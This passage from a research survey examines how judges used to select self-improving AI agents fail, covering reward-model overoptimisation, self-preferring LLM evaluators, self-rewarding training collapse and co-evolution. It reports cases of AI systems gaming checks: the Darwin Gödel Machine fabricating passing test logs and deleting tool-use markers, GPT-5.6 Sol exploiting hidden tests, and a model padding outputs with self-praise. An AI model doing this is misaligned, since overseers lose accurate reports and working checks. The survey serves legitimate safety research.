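Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold, or the agents that researchers now start from may already include the easy improvements. But newer models don't always gain less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent with the evolved scaffold, because the model could do much more than the original tools allowed.

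### What a coding score leaves out

Selection by test results can clearly improve a scaffold without a proof or even a very accurate score. The gain on SWE-bench was too large to be luck, three runs of the Polyglot search gave similar results, and some of the improvements carried over to tasks and models not used in the search.

The tests in these experiments measure only whether a program passes them. For example, the better agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine found generally cost more to run than the starting agent, but its score didn't penalize the added cost. An agent could also write code that passed every test but was insecure or hard to maintain. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation.

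*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This guards against rewrites that score well by luck, but not against a flawed test. Some of SWE-bench's tests were faulty, and in a small experiment on hallucination, the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed the check it was supposed to pass.

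## Evidence on how judges fail when agents are selected by them

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of good work and 10 per cent of bad work. An agent using strategy X does good work 70 per cent of the time. The judge correctly accepts 63 per cent of X's output and wrongly accepts another 3 per cent, so X scores 0.66. Strategy Y does good work only 30 per cent of the time, but its bad work fools the judge 90 per cent of the time. Y scores 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.90 and is selected over X.

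If a strategy does good work at rate $q$, and the judge accepts its good work at rate $a$ and its bad work at rate $b$, then

$$\text{score} = qa + (1-q)b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every strategy and $a$ is larger than $b$, the judge's mistakes narrow the gap between strategies' expected scores, but the better strategy still scores higher on average. The order can change if $b$ differs between strategies. Y would overtake X even if the judge accepted only 56 per cent of Y's bad work.

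Checking the judge in advance might not reveal the problem, because the same judge is right 90 per cent of the time on X's output and 34 per cent of the time on Y's.

Experiments can test whether real judges behave like this and how soon selection produces a strategy like Y. Controlled studies can measure how often a judge is wrong, because the researchers have a separate standard to compare it with. A single recorded case shows only that a failure can happen.

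### Optimising against a learned judge

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training then raises the score that the reward model gives the language model's answers. To find out when this stops helping, researchers would need a very large number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing.

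They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller judges and tracked both scores. They used best-of-$n$, which selects whichever of the model's $n$ answers the judge scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. With both methods, the smaller judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so that $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

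$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the judge. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.0 when $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 with 22,000 answers and to zero with about 24 million, although the judge's own score would keep rising.

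Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Random error in the judge cannot easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller judge's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the judge's but never fall. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, half of each apparent gain would be real. A falling gold score suggests that optimisation is finding answers like Y's, on which the judge is wrong in a consistent direction.

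Larger reward models and more training comparisons both improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the judge any faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is some evidence against the Qwen Team's view that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable, but it comes from only two sizes of an old model. The gold judge was also a model, so the curves show how a small judge diverges from a large one, which may differ from how either diverges from human judgment.

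Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment methods, which train on human preferences without a separate reward model for optimisation to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the outside measure. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also includes methods that select among answers after training.

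The formulas describe a peak but don't predict where it will be for a new judge. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how its location depends on the amount of human data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a model should move from its starting point when its judge has learned from $M$ comparisons. A self-improving agent would need such a rule before the run begins, because it can't see the gold score.

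### Judges that prefer their own work

Many systems use the same model, or copies of it, to produce the work and to judge it. If a model favours its own output, it will accept more of its own mistakes.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether language models favour their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those written by people and by the other models, and tended to prefer their own. When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and the models' preference for it rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise it.

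The models may therefore prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, but Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove this. When they swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preferences on one of the two sets of articles. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or with Llama 2.

Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed many of the judges' verdicts. GPT-4 reversed its verdict in 25 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 per cent and Llama 2 in 89 per cent. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over both orders, and a self-improving agent's judge should do the same.

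When a model prefers its own summary, it is hard to tell favouritism from good judgement, because that summary may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

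The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it has the right answer to 96 of 100 disputed problems and always chooses its own answer on those. If it also chooses its own answer on three or all four of the rest, about 97 per cent of its choices will be correct. It is an excellent judge for most purposes, but a poor one for a self-improving agent built on the same model, because it nearly always accepts the errors that the agent most needs to correct.

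A judge that accepts its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it, because it could not solve the problem itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours itself should accept the substitute less often.

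In 37,448 comparisons, the substitution accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some favouritism remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-72B on the factual questions, the measured preference for its own wrong answers fell from 62.0 to 19.3 per cent. That is still a large effect, but it rests on only 50 questions. On subjective tasks, other models supplied the verdicts treated as correct, so those results are less secure.

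Using a different model as the judge should remove favouritism, but it will not help much if the same questions are hard for the new judge. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that hard questions are usually the larger problem.

Chen and colleagues found that letting a judge reason before its verdict reduced its preference for its own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they repeated the test with their control, and in the Qwen models, reasoning first seemed to increase the preference.

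### Training on one's own grades

Self-rewarding training makes the problem harder because the judge changes whenever the agent does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. They kept a grading example only if it agreed with a human ranking.

The resulting model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded each answer out of five. It graded every answer three times. Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades and trained the next model to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one. They did this twice, with the second model grading the answers used to train the third.

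| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Writing, humanities and similar tasks, graded by GPT-4 | 8.55/10 | 8.79/10 | 9.10/10 |
| Mathematics, coding and reasoning, graded by GPT-4 | 3.83/10 | 4.05/10 | 4.17/10 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
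| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Outside measures only partly matched the model's own grades. GPT-4 rated each new model's answers above those of the one before. In a blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves compared each model's answers with those of a baseline trained only on the instruction-following examples, and the later models beat it by wider margins. But scores on tests with definite answers stayed level or fell. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change, since their training prompts had little to do with those tests.

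The answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may have helped the answers win comparisons, because judges often associate length with quality. The results do not show how much of the improvement would remain among answers of equal length.

The model's judgement seems to have improved a little. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 3 percentage points without any new human grades. The original grading examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. The share of answers it gave full marks that were also people's favourites rose from 41.5 to 44.3 per cent, then fell to 43.2.

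An outside judge also had a small part in the training. Yuan and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop. Claude 2 never corrected the grades, but it may have prevented some of the damage a longer run would have done.

Longer runs with similar methods have often failed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards a model when its answer matches its own most common answer to the same question. If the model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, the reward pushes it towards the correct answer. If the percentages are reversed, the reward pushes it towards the wrong one. Training therefore helps on questions where the model's most common answer is already correct, and accuracy did rise at first. Later the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out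 questions collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

The damage can spread beyond the training task. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared a majority-vote reward with two rewards for confidence. Models whose performance in mathematics collapsed under the confidence rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those that collapsed under majority voting did about as well on those tasks as before.

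Self-training can also leave a model with fewer good answers to choose from. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) drew 32 answers to each problem and had a separate model pick the best. The accuracy of the picks fell from 60.3 per cent before training to 52.6 per cent afterwards, and it dropped in all six reruns. A bonus for exploring recovered 56 per cent of the lost accuracy. A self-improving agent depends on variety in its proposals, so this kind of harm could slow later improvement even if the current version still did well.

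*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a particularly clear case of reward diverging from accuracy. The model generates answers, and an evaluator model responds to questions about them, such as whether they are correct. Accuracy rose strongly and then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

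Some collapses happen while the judge still works. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model practising competitive programming went from passing 25 per cent of problems to 81 per cent in 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Its target score also fell, so the damage was detectable. A system that stored each version and kept the best would still have had the one that scored 81 per cent. Storing old versions doesn't help when the score rises while the model gets worse.

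Self-rewarding training also has theoretical support. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives guarantees for a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This reward reinforces answers the model already rates as likely. It can make a model more consistent in using what it has learned, but it offers no obvious way to correct the model's confident mistakes.

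### Formulas and tests can fail too

A judge that isn't a model can also reward the wrong thing. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Someone watching only for suspicious jumps in the reward would miss such a decline. This is one training run, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

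Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a similar case in an agent that rewrites its own code. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. In one instance, it produced a log showing passing results for software tests that had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, so its later steps relied on the false results.

The researchers tried to use self-improvement to fix this. They added markers that made real tool use detectable, wrote a check that relied on them, and ran the system with that check as the judge. Many of the edits reduced the problem. But in some cases the agent removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and the check then reported success, giving one such version a perfect score.

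The researchers noticed this because the archive records every edit. Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agent's control, but the agent could alter the evidence that this check used. Wu and colleagues' statistical guarantee explicitly excludes this setup because it requires that the agent cannot alter the evaluator or the confirmation tasks.

Sakana AI does not report how often this behaviour occurred, and the experiment was preliminary. It shows that selection can favour disabling a check over passing it honestly, and that a written instruction may not prevent this. It doesn't show that the coding gains in the main experiments came about this way.

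### What the SWE-bench audit found

Software tests in a public benchmark can be wrong, even though they seem a much firmer judge because the agent cannot edit them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any issue they reported.

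They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One set of tests, for instance, required a specific function name that was not in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Such problems are more likely to have bad tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4 per cent. The true rate could be higher, since nobody audited the others, and a problem that a model passes consistently can still have tests that accept faulty code.

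An agent that solved every sound problem but none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best published scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, close to that figure. The Huxley Gödel Machine finished its longer run at only 61.4 per cent, so the tests could still separate better scaffolds from worse ones at that level, even if they had become a poor way to compare the strongest models.

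The benchmark's use of public code creates a second problem, with the opposite effect on scores. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes that the task had not supplied.

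When a search changes only the scaffold, the model's memory stays the same, so memory alone cannot explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. A scaffold could still score higher by helping the model recall more of what it had seen. Given the transfer results reported earlier, this is unlikely to be the main reason for the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, but it remains possible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its public problems have also risen quickly, from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark similarly.

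### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators who catch an agent cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

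METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
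|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR normally uses the first treatment, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure. Counting an attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved the task without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row.

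METR believed that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A self-improving agent that used raw passes as its judge would in effect adopt the third row and select for cheating. Counting detected cheating as failure is better, but it still rewards undetected cheating. METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, and wrote that a much lower rate in future models could be a worrying sign, because training might have taught them to avoid detection.

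### When imperfect judges have been good enough

Selection by most of the judges described here led to real improvement before the judges failed, and some did not fail during the experiment. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have had a better model than they started with. The practical difficulty is finding the peak, which requires at least occasional measurements that don't depend on the judge.

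The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding results are the strongest example with executable tests. Besides the transfer between benchmarks and models, Sakana AI reports that when agents were selected only by their performance on Python exercises, the chosen agent also improved in other programming languages, including Rust and C++. It probably helped that the tests ran the code rather than relying on an opinion about it, that the task-solving agents could not see SWE-bench's private tests, and that the starting agent was weak enough for ordinary improvements to raise its score a lot.

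A search is more likely to exploit its judge when real improvements are hard to find. An agent that can only overwrite whole files can easily gain points from a better editing tool, but near the top of a flawed benchmark, a version may gain more by guessing what the faulty tests accept. Exploitation also becomes more likely with more attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions, far fewer than the thousands of samples in Gao and colleagues' longest experiments.

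Chen and colleagues' results suggest using a learned judge that is itself good at the task. Such a judge has fewer errors to judge, but is no better at spotting the ones that remain.

Some systems have added a small amount of outside checking. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, with another model grading the predictions. The trained model's output began to include praise for its own predictions, which raised its grades. In response, the team based part of the reward on a fixed rule that checks whether a prediction is correct, and gave no credit for praise where the output should be exact. The paper calls the fixed rule a stable anchor because the grading model's biases cannot affect it.

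The team also tried asking the judge which of two outputs came from the real environment. Training hardly progressed, because the judge often rejected predictions almost identical to the real output. A judge that is too strict on good work can therefore stall improvement, even if nothing fools it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* provides the clearest evidence for an anchor. Accuracy had collapsed during training while the reward rose. This did not happen when the researchers repeated the training and gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10 per cent of the questions, or even just 1 per cent. Stopping early could also avoid the collapse, but it left the evaluator as easy to fool as before. Both remedies need some questions with known answers, which not every task has.

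## Methods that improve the judge along with the agent

A judge that learns can keep up with an improving agent. It can write harder tests once the agent passes the old ones, or start penalizing a trick that used to work. But it may also become more lenient, so reliable improvement depends heavily on whether anything outside the loop checks the judge. Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered this problem decades before anyone tried training a judge alongside a language model.

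### Lessons from competitive co-evolution

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and lets the fittest reproduce. Competitive co-evolution uses two populations, each of which tests the other. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) traces their usual names, hosts and parasites, to Hillis's 1990 work. The hosts might be programs that do well when they sort lists correctly, and the parasites might be lists that do well when the programs fail to sort them.

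These methods are attractive because nobody has to supply a good judge at the start. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* describes controllers that evolve only by competing with one another, and points out that a designer would otherwise need an expert opponent before evolving an expert. The opponents also keep changing, so a player cannot overfit to a single one.

Ideally, each side forces the other to improve, but this rarely happens. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each repeat one move until they lose, then switch to the move that would have won. Player A starts with rock and player B with scissors. B loses, so it changes to paper and wins. A then changes to scissors, B to rock, A to paper, B to scissors and A to rock. After six changes, both players are back where they started. Each change turned a loss into a win, so a log of the run would show six improvements,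 but neither player would do any better against an opponent who picks moves at random.

This failure, called cycling, is more likely in intransitive problems, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Even without a full cycle, a score against changing opponents is hard to interpret. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains that a population's fitness can rise because it improved or because its opponents got worse. Fitness can also stay level while both sides improve. The biologist Van Valen named this situation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. The constant pressure can keep a population varied, but *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes how the Red Queen effect can also trap populations in improvements that come and go without accumulating.

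Disengagement happens when one side wins so completely that selection can no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones. If every program in a population fails every test, all the programs score zero, including the one that came closest to passing, and all the tests get perfect scores, whether or not they are useful. Disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side, as it often does between a tester and a coder, because it is much easier to write an impossible test than a program that passes a hard one.

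### Past opponents and fixed opponents

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed keeping a hall of fame, which *Substitution of the Fittest* identifies as the first archive method in co-evolution. The search stores the best players of earlier generations, and new players must face them as well as their current opponents. In the example above, the hall of fame would soon contain all three moves. Every move would then win once, draw once and lose once against it, so switching would no longer look like progress.

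Rosin and Belew also changed how players earn fitness. Under competitive fitness sharing, all the players who beat an opponent split the credit for beating it. If nine players beat opponent X and only one beats opponent Y, a win over X is worth a ninth of a point and a win over Y is worth a whole point. A player with a rare skill can therefore survive even if it loses most of its games. Their shared sampling method reduces the number of games by testing players against a small but varied set of opponents.

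Competing against more past opponents can help, as a recent experiment with language models shows. In the programming game Core War, small programs called warriors try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model helps evolve warriors to beat earlier ones. Using ten past opponents instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors by 77 per cent.

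A hall of fame also has a drawback. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) summarises work by Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots. They suggested that as the hall of fame grows, selection may increasingly favour strategies that do well against past generations over those that do well against current opponents. If a player faces each of 99 former champions and the current one equally often, the current one accounts for 1 per cent of its score.

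All the players in a hall of fame also come from the same run, so beating them proves little about strategies that the run never produced. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* suggests using opponents from a separate run as a validation set. The 2015 review describes a poker experiment in which Noble and Watson added hand-written strategies that never changed. These strategies provide a stable standard because neither population can weaken them.

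Programs that learn chess or Go by playing themselves avoid part of the problem, because the rules are a fixed judge that neither player can influence. But the rules determine only who won a particular game, not whether the winner would beat other opponents. Core War also has fixed rules, and its warriors still formed cycles. When one language model grades another's essay, no fixed rules determine the grade, so even a single result is uncertain.

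### Letting a computer check the answer

Running computer code can check an answer, much as the rules of a game determine who won. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model both to invent programming problems and to solve them. To make a typical problem, the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples, and the interpreter checks its answer.

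The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for proposing that problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This guards against disengagement, since trivial or impossible problems earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues say the formula favours moderate difficulty, which is roughly right on average because very hard problems usually end with no successes and so earn nothing. If the true success rate is $p$ and the model makes eight attempts, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26 per cent. In any single set of eight attempts, however, a problem solved once earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns only 0.5.

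Training raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Two models with 7 billion parameters also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. "Zero data" means that people supplied no practice problems for this training, but the models had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

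*Absolute Zero* uses an interpreter to mark every answer by the same rule throughout the run. Only the problems change, so the method has a fixed judge with a changing set of tests. The interpreter cannot check whether a problem is worth practising, or whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

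CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), improves the tests along with the programs. One model writes several programs and several unit tests for each task, and the system runs every program against every test. A program's reward is the number of tests it passes from a separate set that the model did not write. A generated test scores well if it passes the correct programs and fails the wrong ones.

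Suppose six of ten programs are correct. A test that passes all six and rejects three of the four wrong ones earns 3 points. A test that passes every program earns nothing. A test that rejects a correct program and passes a wrong one loses a point. The tester therefore gains nothing by writing lenient or impossible tests.

*RM-RF* (2026), a paper on predicting test results without running code, describes CURE as learning without any correct programs to copy, and reports notable gains over coding models of similar size. But separate tests still anchor CURE by determining which programs count as correct. *RM-RF* also describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch bugs in another model's code. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters became better at writing tests than GPT-4.1, which suggests that a small judge can learn to find faults well when there are definite faults to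 find.

### Letting the model supply the answer

Most questions can't be settled by running a program. In R-Zero, a challenger invents questions and a solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the training label. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero the first ungrounded self-play method, because the model produces both the questions and the answers. R-Zero's labels have the same weakness as the majority-vote rewards described earlier.

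The challenger can also make these labels less accurate as it gets better at writing hard questions. Suppose the most common answer is right for 90 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones. If the challenger moves from three quarters easy questions to three quarters hard ones, label accuracy falls from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, even if the solver is as good as before. The solver would then train on nearly twice as many wrong labels. The rock-paper-scissors example did not have this problem, because the players knew who had won.

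*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* keeps R-Zero's loop but adds a small amount of human material. Its method, R-Few, gives the challenger human examples to guide the questions it writes. The solver then practises on medium-difficulty questions from both the synthetic and human sets. The human material does more to keep the questions on topic than to keep the answers to the synthetic questions correct. The paper also compares R-Few with SPICE, which bases its questions and answers on documents in a large collection. A document is a stronger check on an answer than R-Few's human examples are, provided that the document is accurate and the model interprets it correctly.

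*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) gives one model three roles. A proposer writes questions, a solver answers them and a judge scores both. The proposer earns one reward when the judge considers a question clear and solvable, and another when the judge gives the solver's answers low marks, which suggests the question is difficult. The aim is to improve the model's general problem-solving, including on problems whose answers no program can check. But all the rewards depend on the model's own judgments, with no external check.

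An error in the judge can affect the choice of questions as well as the marking. If the judge wrongly rejects correct answers on some topic, questions on that topic will look difficult, and the proposer will get more reward for asking them. The solver will then practise most on the topic where the marking is worst.

*Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) applies the same idea to deep research, in which an agent searches for sources and writes a long report. It trains a proposer, a solver and a judge together. Its 8-billion-parameter model did better on three benchmarks than the strongest open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the results were worse when any of the three parts was not trained. This is good evidence that a judge can usefully change during training, but it does not show that the judge would stay useful in a longer run.

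*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains a researcher and an evaluator together. The training questions come from Reddit users, and the researcher searches a local collection of documents. The questions and documents come from outside the loop, which keeps the tasks realistic, but they constrain the evaluator only weakly because they don't show which of two reports is better. The experiments tested the resulting agents on two outside benchmarks, using one scaffold that acts step by step and another that plans first. Such benchmarks can reveal a bad evaluator after training, but they don't correct it during training.

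### Rubrics that change with the agent

Other methods still rely on the judge's opinion but try to make it more specific by using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking an answer. One criterion might be whether medical advice mentions a dangerous symptom. A fixed rubric can fail to separate better answers from worse ones early or late in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a strict rubric may give a weak model uniformly low scores, which do not help it learn.

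The method in *EvoRubrics* trains a rubric generator against the agent within each training step. As the agent improves, the generator looks for finer criteria that the agent's answers still miss. The paper reports steadier rewards and consistent gains compared with fixed rubrics, and argues that this competition can supply a learning signal "even without external supervision". If the method does run without such supervision, it has no anchor in the sense used here. The competition may then reward a criterion that separates answers by some irrelevant habit as much as one that separates good answers from better ones.

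Rubric methods differ in how much outside information they need, and *EvoLM* (2026) compares several. RLCER trains the agent and rubric generator together, but needs tasks whose answers a program can verify. Rubric-ARM trains the rubric generator and the judge on pairs of answers where the preferred one is already known. EvoLM needs no outside labels. One of its tests used a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, on the theory that a good enough rubric makes even a small judge useful.

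*EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, keeps a set of base rubrics throughout training and adds new criteria based on the agent's current answers. It also stores selected criteria for later rounds, which, like a hall of fame, prevents the agent from abandoning old requirements as soon as the judge starts using new ones. How well the method anchors the judge depends on the base rubrics.

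Rubric methods improve agents. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports an average of 73.0 over eight benchmarks for its own method, ahead of fixed rubrics, a conventional reward model, RLCER, Rubric-ARM and EvoLM. These are comparisons of complete training methods, so they cannot isolate the effect of having outside labels.

### A judge built from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how small an anchor can be. Their system, Double Ratchet, is for tasks that start without a reliable metric. It improves a metric together with an agent's skills, which are instructions that the agent writes, revises and reuses.

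Such an agent depends on its judge to remove bad skills as well as to reward good ones. According to *The Blind Curator* (2026), an agent retires a skill after seeing it fail, so a judge that misses certain failures can silently keep the agent from retiring bad skills. The library of skills may then grow until the agent does worse than it would with no skills.

Double Ratchet builds its metric from small detectors, each for one kind of drawback. For a written report, one detector might flag claims without a source and another might flag parts of the question left unanswered. The system tries detectors in different combinations, keeps the useful ones and retires the rest. People can read the resulting metric and see why an output lost marks, which is much harder with a single model's overall grade.

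To choose between combinations, the system uses ten reference items with trusted verdicts and consensus over unlabelled outputs, which provide much more material than the ten items. It also audits the metric against an anchor held out from the search.

The audit is important because ten items are so few. A useless metric with an even chance of matching each verdict will match at least nine of the ten about 1 per cent of the time. If the system tries 100 unrelated useless metrics, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three. The held-out anchor tests the judge just as a held-out test would test an agent.

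Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on short Python programs, database queries of the kind a large company might need, and reports with no reference answer. They compared it with the same skill loop using the correct answers or, for the reports, the best available rubric. With its evolved metric, Double Ratchet achieved between 88 and 110 per cent of the comparison loop's gain on held-out tasks.

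This is a strong result for the programs and queries, which can be checked against correct answers. It is harder to interpret for the reports, because the rubric used in the comparison may have been flawed. A figure above 100 per cent could mean that the evolved metric was the better guide, or it could be chance.

In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the guards that tied the metric to the anchor, and the metric collapsed into what they call "a vacuous detector". Removing the lifecycle, the process that creates and retires detectors, did not cause this collapse. The anchor therefore prevented a failure that the evolutionary search could not prevent by itself.

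The ten reference examples probably helped by ruling out judges that don't distinguish good work from bad. One easy way to reach a consensus on unlabelled outputs is to give them all the same verdict, as a detector that never finds a fault does. If the reference examples include both good and bad outputs, such a detector will get some of them wrong. Ten examples can't define good work, and the experiment doesn't show that ten would be enough for a more varied task or a much longer search.

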